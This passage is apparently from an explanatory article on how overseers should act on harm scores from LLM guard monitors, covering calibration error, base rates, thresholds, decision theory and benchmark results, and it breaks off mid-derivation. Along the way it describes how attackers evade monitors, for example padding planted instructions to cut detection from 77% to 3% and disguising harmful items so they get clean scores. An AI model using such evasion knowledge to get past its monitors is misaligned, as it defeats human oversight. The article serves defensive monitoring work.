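# How overseers should act on safety scores from overconfident monitors

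## What a monitor's score is and when it can be trusted

Companies that deploy large language models commonly run a second automated system, called a monitor, to look for harm. The monitor reads what users type, what the model answers or, when the model works as an agent with tools, the transcript of what it did. It gives each item a score from 0 to 1, which developers present as the probability that the item is harmful. An overseer then decides what happens to the item. The overseer may be a person on a review team or a few lines of code that block everything scored above 0.8.

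Of the items a monitor scores at 0.98, often well under 98% are harmful, even though the score looks like a 98% probability of harm. How much an overseer can trust the score depends on how the monitor produces it and on whether current inputs resemble the ones its developers tuned it on.

### From words to a number

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set out a design that many later monitors share. The monitor is a language model fine-tuned to use a fixed format. Its input contains an instruction, a numbered list of forbidden categories such as violence or criminal planning, and the conversation to check. Its output must begin with "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing each word, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every word it might write, and converts the logits into probabilities. The score comes from the probabilities for the first word.

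Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion, which keeps the two label words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit of each word. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If the logit for "unsafe" is 3 higher, the score is 0.95, and if it is 6 higher, the score is 0.998. Details vary between designs. *Granite Guardian* (2024), for instance, uses "Yes" and "No" as its labels and adds up the probabilities of different spellings of each.

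The score measures how strongly the network favours one word over another. It isn't computed from a count of harmful items, so several things besides the chance of harm can move it, including training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in those answers. Its accuracy on new examples may not rise to match. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers are both accurate and well calibrated, so this is a tendency rather than a rule.

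Wording also affects the score. When Liu and colleagues gave the original Llama Guard a single blank space to judge, it assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5%. When they gave it only the word "unsafe", that probability fell to 18.2%.

Monitors that write out their reasoning before the verdict tend to give scores of zero or one, probably because the reasoning has largely settled which word comes next. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such monitor's scores were zero or one, which leaves almost no range for adjusting a cut-off.

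A score can also be a default value rather than a measurement. According to OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in every category that the service can check only in text. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, limited three reasoning models to 16 output tokens (word fragments). None returned a valid score on any of 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the allowance. A pipeline that turns an empty reply into a default score would have recorded a number each time.

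### Calibration and overconfidence

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often items are harmful, so about 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are harmful. Calibration describes many scores taken together, so no single item can confirm or refute it. An overconfident monitor is miscalibrated because its scores are closer to 0 or 1 than the true frequencies.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator takes $n$ items with known labels and sorts them into $M$ bins by the monitor's confidence in its own verdict. A score of 0.98 is a verdict of "harmful" with confidence 0.98, and a score of 0.02 is a verdict of "harmless" with the same confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ the evaluator compares the average confidence with the accuracy, meaning the share of verdicts that were right, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

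$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The table works this through for an invented monitor and 1,000 items.

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
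| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.1080 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.153. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the monitor is nearly certain but wrong one time in five. In the lowest bin the monitor is slightly *under*confident, since it is right more often than its confidence implies, but that gap adds to the total just as the others do. ECE therefore doesn't show whether a monitor is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap does. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) calculates it by subtracting the observed frequency from the stated probability, so a positive result means overconfidence.

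The bins also mix two errors that an overseer would want to distinguish. A harmful item scored 0.02 and a harmless item scored 0.98 both fall in the top bin as confident mistakes, though the first error lets an attack through and the second annoys a user.

### Ranking is a separate matter

A monitor can rank items correctly while getting the numbers wrong, or the reverse. The standard measure of ranking ability is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

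Suppose a monitor exaggerates the probability of harm. Given 100 transcripts, 10 of them harmful, it scores every harmful one 0.99 and every harmless one 0.90. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.81 because it assigns a 90% probability of harm to the 90 harmless transcripts. An overseer who blocks everything above 0.5 will block all 100, while one who has seen some labelled examples and blocks above 0.95 will make no mistakes.

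The flat monitor gives all 100 transcripts a score of 0.10. Since 10% of them are harmful, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But it is useless for deciding which transcripts to block, because its AUROC is 0.5 and every cut-off blocks either all of them or none.

Rescaling can fix the exaggerating monitor's scores but not the flat one's, so developers tend to put ranking first. But an overseer who weighs a score against the consequences of a wrong block and a wrong pass is using it as a probability, which requires more than good ranking. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists two openly available monitors, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, as among the strongest classifiers it tested but less reliable in their confidence.

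### Thresholds and rare harm

Suppose an AI company monitors 1,000,000 agent transcripts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, which is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, is then 0.1%. The overseer picks a threshold, and the pipeline flags every transcript that scores at or above it. At this threshold, the monitor flags 95% of the harmful transcripts, so its miss rate is 5%. It also flags 5% of the harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate.

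| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. Here it is 950 out of 50,900, or about 1.9%, so a reviewer would open roughly 53 harmless transcripts for each harmful one. Precision is this low because harmful transcripts are very rare. The flag is still informative, since a flagged transcript is about 19 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random.

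The general formula, with $\pi$ for the base rate, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times (1 - \text{miss rate})}{\pi \times (1 - \text{miss rate}) + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false-positive term dominates the denominator. For half the alerts in this example to be true while the monitor still catches 95% of the harm, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.095%, some fifty times lower than it is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches for computer break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits such a system. The same problem arises in medicine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of those screened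 have cancer, only about 7% of positive results are true. Psychologists call judging such a result without allowing for the 1% base-rate neglect.

AUROC does not reveal any of this, because it does not depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested a detector that looks for agents acting on an attacker's planted instructions. Its AUROC was 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%. By the paper's formula, precision would be 0.4% with attacks in 0.1% of sessions. The 7.6% figure also depended on the mix of harmless sessions. It rose to 11.7% when these were all ordinary sessions and fell to 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", the harmless sessions that the detector most often mistook for attacks.

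Test sets rarely have such a small share of harmful items. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test samples. Of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues collected for Llama Guard, 7,228 were safe, so close to half were harmful. This mismatch alone can make a monitor overconfident. On a test set that is half harmful, the monitor in the million-transcript example would have a precision of 95%, and an average score of 0.95 on flagged items would be calibrated. On traffic where 0.1% is harmful, with nothing else changed, the same average score would be about fifty times the actual probability that a flagged item is harmful.

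When harmful transcripts are rare, a low ECE can also hide missed attacks. A monitor that scored all 1,000,000 transcripts at 0 would miss every harmful one and still have an ECE of 0.001. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves that $m$ confidently missed attacks among $N$ items add at most $m/N$ to the ECE, however certain the monitor was about each one. One detector in that study had an ECE of 0.06 overall and 0.91 on the attacks alone. A low ECE on mostly harmless traffic is therefore weak evidence that a monitor's low scores can be trusted.

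### When the inputs change

Developers choose a threshold on past data, and the threshold stays valid only while new inputs resemble that data. Ordinary drift breaks that condition. *DriftGuard* (2026), on the moderation of toxic comments, lists the standard types: covariate shift, a change in the inputs, such as new slang; label shift, a change in the share of inputs that are harmful; and concept drift, a change in which inputs count as harmful. Engineers can also cause drift by updating the model. OpenAI warns customers that it keeps upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, so policies that rely on particular values may need recalibration. In the simulated model updates of *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a safety classifier's calibration error rose from 6.1% to 26.9% while its average confidence stayed high.

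Adversarial shift is a change in inputs caused by someone trying to evade the monitor. Drift has no such aim, so it may make scores too high on some inputs and too low on others. An attacker looks for inputs on which the monitor is wrong in the attacker's favour, so the errors are concentrated among the low scores. The change can be as crude as padding. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of it to the text an attacker had planted, the share of attacks their detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They measured only the scores, not whether the padded attacks would still have worked.

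Evasion can also leave overall traffic looking normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes how fraudsters shape their transactions to match legitimate ones, so that a check for unusual inputs finds nothing while the fraud model's verdicts get worse. Either kind of change can go unnoticed because, as Leong notes, a classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, and in production these usually don't arrive in real time.

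### The people who receive the scores

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendation, or on the absence of one, when other evidence shows that the system is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes omission errors, where a user misses a problem because no alert appeared, from commission errors, where a user follows a mistaken alert.

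Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, more weakly or not at all after being exposed to many that needed no action. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition across 32 publications, but most described staff who become desensitised and then respond late or inadequately.

### What an overseer can do with a score

An overseer can block an item, pass it, or escalate it to a human or a more resource-intensive automated check. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a monitor for prompts in Bangla, uses all three. It refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if its uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of its most likely label, is at least 0.45. It passes everything else.

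This is an example of selective escalation, which means sending only some items onward, by a stated rule. If the monitor is overconfident, this rule can miss harmful prompts, because a prompt that the monitor confidently labels safe has low uncertainty and is not sent to a reviewer. *PGuard* (2026) instead uses a low-compute monitor to score all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a slower model that reasons about the case. The slower model can reject false alarms, but it cannot catch an attack that the first monitor failed to flag. OpenAI advises customers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block.

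The fourth action is to treat the monitor itself as suspect and check whether its scores, not just the one for a single transcript, still mean what they did when someone chose the threshold. Some grounds for suspicion are simple, such as an empty reply or an error message in place of a score, and Leong recommends counting empty replies as failures. Others require statistics to detect. Leong's system stores a sample of scores from normal operation, compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with it, and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain. The alarm doesn't identify which recent verdicts were wrong, but the overseer should respond by getting some items labelled by hand before relying on the threshold again. The absence of an alarm is limited reassurance, because a few attacks with ordinary-looking scores would hardly change the distribution.

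## Decision theory: how a miscalibrated score should change the action

An overseer who must either block or pass a transcript can make two mistakes. Blocking a harmless transcript is a false alarm and passing a harmful one is a miss, and the two rarely cost the same. Call the costs $C_{FA}$ and $C_{miss}$, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the transcript is harmful with probability $p$, blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ and passing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$. Blocking is cheaper when

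$$p > t = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}$$

The action threshold $t$ is the true probability of harm above which the overseer should act. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, $t$ is 1/20, or 5%. It is 50% only if the two errors are equally bad.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule for the general case, where all four outcomes can have a cost. The rule depends only on how much worse it is to block a harmless item than to pass it, and how much worse it is to pass a harmful item than to block it. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, a developer who counts the revenue lost by blocking a harmless user should also count the revenue lost by blocking a harmful one.

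Few overseers can quantify the harm of a miss, but many can say how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one. Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer. That is four unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so the doctor's threshold for a biopsy is a 20% risk of cancer.

The rule requires a true probability, but the overseer has only a score. Some designs use the score as if it were that probability. For example, Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assume that scores are perfectly calibrated when they calculate which cases to decide automatically and which to send to a person.

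### When a score of 0.01 means 9%

A simple model of miscalibration uses the logit function, which is the logarithm of the odds: $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Van Calster and Vickers relate the true probability $p$ to the score $s$ by

$$\text{logit}(p) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(s)$$

A calibrated score has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. When $b$ is below 1, the scores are too extreme, or overconfident. Van Calster and Vickers call this overfitting. For a monitor that computes its score from the words "safe" and "unsafe", $\text{logit}(s)$ is the gap between the network's raw outputs for the two words, so $b = 0.5$ means that the gap is twice as wide as it should be.

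If $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, the true log odds are half the reported log odds, so the true odds are the square root of the reported odds. A score of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, so the true odds are 1 to 9.95 and the true probability is about 9%.

| Score | True probability of harm |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 3.1% |
| 0.0028 | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% |
| 0.05 | 18.7% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 90.9% |

An overseer who wants to block at a true probability of 5% needs to convert that threshold into a score. If the monitor reports the square of the true odds, true odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 361, a score of about 0.0028. Applying the 5% threshold directly to the score would wrongly pass everything scoring between 0.0028 and 0.05.

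Suppose a monitor gives 10,000 transcripts a score of 0.01, and missing a harmful transcript is as bad as 19 false alarms. The overseer expects 100 of the transcripts to be harmful, so passing them all seems as bad as 1,900 false alarms, while blocking them all would cause 9,900. In fact 913 are harmful. Passing them all is therefore as bad as about 17,300 false alarms, while blocking them all would have caused about 9,100.

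The same overconfidence causes no loss at the top of the scale. A score of 0.99 should be 0.91, but both are far above 5%, so the overseer blocks either way. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, miscalibration causes a loss only at scores where correcting the score would change the decision, and that the expected loss per item at those scores is $(C_{FA}+C_{miss})$ times the distance between the true probability and $t$. In this example, the loss is greatest just below a score of 0.05, where passing an item is worse than blocking it by the equivalent of 2.7 false alarms on average. If a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss, the losses would instead fall on scores between 0.95 and 0.997.

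Assuming $a = 0$ puts the crossing point, where the score equals the true probability, at 0.5. Scores below it are too low and scores above it are too high. When harm is rare, the crossing point can be much lower. In one of Van Calster and Vickers's simulations, 20% of patients had the disease and the crossing point was at 28%. Suppose a monitor has $b = 0.5$ but crosses at 1%. A true probability of 5% then corresponds to a score of about 0.22, so an overseer who applies the 5% threshold directly to the score will block too much. Overconfidence leads to extra misses only when the action threshold is below the crossing point. Lowering the threshold just because the monitor is known to be overconfident can therefore make things worse.

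Van Calster and Vickers measured the harm from miscalibration on 500,000 simulated patients, using a model with an AUROC of 0.76. With $b$ at 0.5 or 0.25, following the model was worse than treating everyone for a range of thresholds below the disease rate, and worse than treating no one for a range above it. Underconfident scores also reduced the benefit, but never made the model worse than either default. They found the same pattern in real data when they applied a Norwegian hospital's model for testicular cancer patients to patients at an American hospital. Its slope there was 0.53, and at thresholds up to 15% it did worse than classifying every patient as positive, a harm that recalibration removed.

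An overseer can check for this kind of failure without knowing $a$ or $b$. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a score-based rule beats blocking everything exactly when the share of harmful items among those it passes is below $t$, and beats passing everything exactly when its precision is above $t$. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 transcripts, precision was 1.9%, and about 0.005% of the passed transcripts were harmful. Blocking whatever that monitor flags is therefore better than blocking everything or passing everything if a miss is between about 53 and 19,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In practice, the share of harmful items among those passed is hard to estimate, because it is so low that someone has to label a lot of ordinary traffic to measure it.

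### Recalibrating or moving the threshold

An overseer who knows how scores relate to true probabilities can either correct every score and keep the 5% threshold, or leave the scores alone and block items that score 0.0028 or higher. Both methods block the same items. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the true probability never falls as the score rises. If $c(s)$ is the true probability at score $s$, the condition $c(s) \ge t$ is then equivalent to $s \ge s_t$, where $s_t$ is the lowest score at which $c(s)$ reaches $t$. Neither method saves work over the other, because both require an estimate of $c$.

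Elkan recommended moving the threshold for naive Bayes classifiers, whose scores are usually too extreme but in roughly the right order. He advised finding the new threshold by experiment on labelled data.

Recalibrating the scores is more convenient than adjusting the cut-off when the stakes vary from item to item. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a payment gains \$20 if it is fraudulent and loses \$20 if it is legitimate, while approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it is legitimate. A \$100 payment should therefore be refused when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a \$1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. An agent monitor is in the same position if some transcripts involve deleting a database and others involve reading a calendar. The same corrected probabilities can be used for both kinds of transcript, with a different cut-off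 for each.

When only the base rate has changed, the overseer can correct the score without labelling new items. Elkan's formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds from the score by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. For the earlier monitor, calibrated on a half-harmful test set and then run on traffic that is 0.1% harmful, the formula turns a score of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) into odds of 19 to 999, or about 1.9%. An overseer who wants to act when the probability of harm reaches 5% should therefore wait for a score of about 0.98. The formula assumes that harmful and harmless items each still look the way they did in the test set, so it does not work against someone who has learned to disguise an attack.

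Neither method can help a monitor that ranks no better than chance, such as the earlier one that scored every transcript 0.10. Ranking can also fail within a group of items that share a score. Suppose 1,000 prompts score 0.02 and 40 of them are harmful, so the score should be 0.04. At a threshold of 5%, the overseer passes them all, and the 40 misses do as much harm as 760 false alarms. If all 40 harmful prompts are among 100 that use an unusual encoding, blocking those 100 would cause only 60 false alarms. A rule that uses only the score can't single out those 100 prompts, however well the score is recalibrated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation within a score the grouping loss, and reducing it requires a better monitor or a rule that also uses the input.

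### How much a clean score can prove

An attacker who disguises harmful items creates this kind of group, which limits how strongly any low score can indicate that an item is harmless. Let $f_0(s)$ and $f_1(s)$ be the score distributions for harmless items and undisguised harmful items. If a share $e$ of harmful items is disguised so well that their scores follow $f_0$, the distribution for all harmful items is $(1-e)f_1(s) + e f_0(s)$.

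The likelihood ratio says how strongly a score favours harm. It is the distribution for harmful items divided by the distribution for harmless ones:

$$\text{LR}(s) = \frac{(1-e)f_1(s) + e f_0(s)}{f_0(s)} = (1-e)\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} + e \;\ge\; e$$

The first term can shrink to zero, but $e$ remains. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the score are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so

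$$\text{odds of harm} \;\ge\; e \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With a base rate $\pi$ of 1% and $e = 0.2$, even the cleanest possible score divides the odds of harm by at most five, from 1 to 99 down to 0.2 to 99, so the probability of harm can't fall below about 0.2%. If the monitor prints 0.000001, the overseer should read it as 0.002.

This floor also limits which items an overseer can pass. If a miss is more than 495 times as bad as a false alarm, the action threshold is below 0.2% and no score is low enough to justify passing an item. With a base rate of 0.1%, the miss would have to be more than 4,995 times as bad.

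The derivation assumes that disguised items have the same score distribution as harmless ones. If attackers push their scores below what ordinary traffic usually gets, the lowest scores are more suspicious than the formula implies. For a pair of monitors, $e$ is the share of harmful items that look harmless to both, so a second monitor lowers the floor only if it catches some of what the first one misses. If each monitor misses 20% independently, the joint share is 4%, but if the same disguise works on both, it stays at 20% and the second clean score adds no information.

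The classical way to choose between two hypotheses is to multiply the likelihood ratios of all the observations. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, observed that one ratio close to zero can outweigh all the others. Suppose three steps of an agent's transcript each have a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of harm and a fourth has a ratio of one in a million. The product is 1, which favours neither hypothesis. Huber proposed limiting each ratio to a fixed minimum and maximum. With a minimum of 0.2, the product in this example is 200,000.

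*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) explains that Huber's test has the best possible worst-case performance when its cut-offs are chosen to suit the two distributions and the share of contaminated data. The test needs a maximum as well as a minimum because Huber allowed for contamination under both hypotheses. The disguise argument assumes contamination only under the harmful hypothesis, so it gives only a minimum. If the disguise hides a whole transcript, that minimum applies to the transcript as a whole, and even fifty clean steps together give no more evidence of safety than $e$ allows.

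### When nobody knows how much harm is disguised

The value of $e$ is hard to estimate because successful disguises are rarely detected. Suppose an overseer thinks that $e$ is probably 0.02 but could be 0.5. The base rate is 1%, a miss is 300 times as bad as a false alarm, and the item has the safest possible score. The overseer can also escalate the item to a reviewer who, for simplicity, is always right and always available. Escalating is 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the expected losses, measured in false alarms.

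| Action | If $e$ = 0.02 | If $e$ = 0.5 | Average, weighted 80% and 20% | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 0.06 | 1.51 | 0.35 | 1.51 |
| Block | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Escalate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A Bayesian overseer puts a probability on each value of $e$ and minimises the average cost. The likelihood ratio is linear in $e$, so for a single item only the mean of $e$ affects the decision. With weights of 80% and 20%, the mean is 0.116, almost all of it from the pessimistic case, and the overseer passes the item. A small shift in the weights, to 75% and 25%, raises the average cost of passing to 0.42 and makes escalation the better option.

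An advantage of the Bayesian approach is that evidence can change the answer. Suppose user complaints uncover ten harmful transcripts, three of which had clean scores. If undisguised harm never gets a clean score, this result is about 140 times as likely when $e$ is 0.5 as when it is 0.02, and the probability of the pessimistic case rises from 20% to about 97%. This assumes the ten are a fair sample of all harmful transcripts, but disguised harm is probably harder for users to notice too, so the true $e$ may be higher than this sample suggests.

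A minimax overseer ignores the weights and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means escalating, or blocking if there is no reviewer. If $e$ is known only to lie in some range, minimax uses the top of the range. Vallinayagam and colleagues confirm that this is the right way to set up Huber's test when the contamination is known only to lie between two values. For some pairs of distributions, they show that slightly overestimating the contamination greatly increases the number of observations the test needs, while slightly underestimating it can make the test no better than guessing, with the two error rates adding up to 1. They built these pairs to be difficult, so such large effects may not be typical, but the result is still a reason to err on the high side.

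Minimax can also be applied to regret, the difference between an action's loss and the loss from the best available action. Without a reviewer, the regret from passing the item is at most 0.51 and the regret from blocking it is at most 0.94. Passing therefore minimizes the worst-case regret, even though blocking minimizes the worst-case loss. An instruction to prepare for the worst needs to specify which of these to minimize.

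Imprecise-probability rules start from the complaint that an overseer may have no grounds for 80% rather than 75%. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory that rational agents maximise expected utility. Under these rules the overseer keeps a whole set of probabilities, here one for each $e$ from 0.02 to 0.5. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare three ways of deciding with such a set, which all reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has one member:

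- Γ-maximin picks the action with the best worst-case expected utility. In this example it gives the same answer as minimax.
- Maximality discards an action only if some single alternative is better under every probability in the set. It discards blocking, because escalating is cheaper for every $e$.
- E-admissibility keeps an action only if it is the best one under at least one probability in the set. Passing is best when $e$ is below about 0.13 and escalating is best above that, so both survive.

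Maximality and E-admissibility reflect what the overseer doesn't know, but here they don't settle whether to pass or escalate. A person can use judgement to choose, but an automated pipeline needs a tie-breaker, and choosing one reopens the question of whether to decide by the average or the worst case.

### The objection that worst-case rules block everything

The usual complaint about worst-case reasoning is that it always ends in refusal. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, give formulas that show how this can happen. They assume that the decision-maker knows only that the score is off by at most $\alpha$ at any point on the scale, and they find the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret. For low values of $t$ it is

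$$\hat{t} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le \alpha/2 \\ 2t - \alpha & \text{if } \alpha/2 \le t \le \alpha \\ t & \text{if } \alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

With $t$ at 5%, the threshold stays the same if the monitor's error is at most 4 percentage points. An error of up to 8 points lowers the threshold to 2%, and an error of up to 10 points lowers it to zero, so the rule blocks everything. The overconfident monitor with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$ is wrong by as much as 15 points. An overseer who knew only that figure would have to block all traffic, but one who knew the whole curve could pass everything that scored below 0.0028.

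Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. When a model was already well calibrated, the threshold for a bounded maximum error was often too cautious and reduced the model's benefit. A version based on average calibration error did slightly better than the ordinary threshold. It helped much more on patients who had been short of oxygen, for whom the model was badly calibrated, and removed almost all of the harm from following the model in that group.

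In *What Can Be Enforced*, Ray (2026) scored 132 instructions, 35 of them attack goals, with 23 AI judges, and used half the data to set a threshold guaranteed to miss at most 5% of attacks on average. For every judge, the resulting rule blocked everything. This is little evidence about the judges, because half of 35 is only 17 or 18, and the standard method needs at least 19 harmful examples to guarantee a 5% miss rate without blocking everything. Ray also proves that, however much data is available, a rule that never misses an attack must block every harmless action if disguised attacks can receive any score that harmless actions receive.

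One reply to the objection is that uncertainty about $e$ alone doesn't force the overseer to block everything. Even if every harmful item is disguised, a clean score leaves the probability of harm at the base rate. With a base rate of 1% and an action threshold of 5%, the minimax overseer still passes clean items. This overseer blocks everything only if the base rate is above the threshold or if they can't put an upper limit on it. The overseer needs an estimate of $e$ to use the more optimistic minimum of 0.2% from the earlier example, but not to pass clean items at 1%.

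Another reply is to be cautious only about what is unknown. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) considers all the true probabilities compatible with a forecaster's calibration guarantee and derives the decision rule that does best against the worst of them. This rule ignores the forecast and takes the safest action when there is no guarantee, and takes the forecast at face value when calibration is full. The paper also proves that taking the score at face value is still the best worst-case policy under a much weaker condition, which is that scores match outcomes on average within each group of items that receive the same action. For a single threshold, that means checking the blocked group and the passed group, which is far less work than checking every point on the scale.

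Kiyani and colleagues tested a related rule on two regression datasets. It did better than trusting the forecast when the data changed in ways that preserved the guarantee, and almost as well when nothing changed. But an attacker has no reason to preserve the guarantee. An overseer who verified the passed group last month knows about last month's attacks, and a new disguise widens the set of possible probabilities again.

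The worst-case rule is sometimes right. If a miss is more than 495 times as bad as a false alarm and a fifth of harmful items are disguised, then at a base rate of 1% a Bayesian overseer with an accurate value for $e$ would also block everything. Even heavy blocking may leave a system partly usable. In Ray's test of an agent with a strict monitor, the monitor blocked 78% of the agent's actions. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, while completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

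## Benchmark measurements of overconfidence in safety classifiers

To correct a score, an overseer has to know how far it is from the true frequency of harm. Most published estimates of this gap come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or responses that people have labelled harmful or harmless. In a broad early comparison, Liu and colleagues tested nine openly available guard models (monitors built from language models) on twelve datasets. All nine can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts.

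WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. But ECE varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse them.

ECE doesn't show whether a guard is overconfident or underconfident, so Liu and colleagues also plotted confidence against accuracy. On WildGuardMix, a mixed set of 1,725 prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, more than their accuracy justified. The appendix describes six of the nine guards as overconfident. The exceptions are MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards.

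The Llama Guard models' errors were mostly misses. On WildGuardMix, the first version missed 60.9% of harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones, while version 3 missed 34.9% and flagged 4.4%. Their overconfidence was therefore mostly in low scores that should have been higher, which is the more serious kind for an overseer who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. Each model contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is noise. On 64 responses, a perfectly calibrated monitor with confidences spread evenly from 50% to 100% would have an ECE of about 11% by chance. Chance could explain many of the smaller differences, but the Zephyr figure is too large for that.

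### Can an accurate guard have an ECE of 34.9%?

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreak prompts, which people or programs write to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, so this guard was accurate. Arithmetically, a guard this accurate cannot be overconfident enough to produce an ECE that high.

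In any overconfident bin, the gap is confidence minus accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed one minus the accuracy, which is the share of wrong verdicts in the bin. Adding up the bins gives

$$\text{overconfident part of ECE} \le \text{error rate}$$

F1 limits the error rate. If $TP$ is the number of harmful items caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses, then $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$. The error rate is highest when there are no correctly passed harmless items, so

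$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{FP+FN}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{2(1-F_1)}{2-F_1}$$

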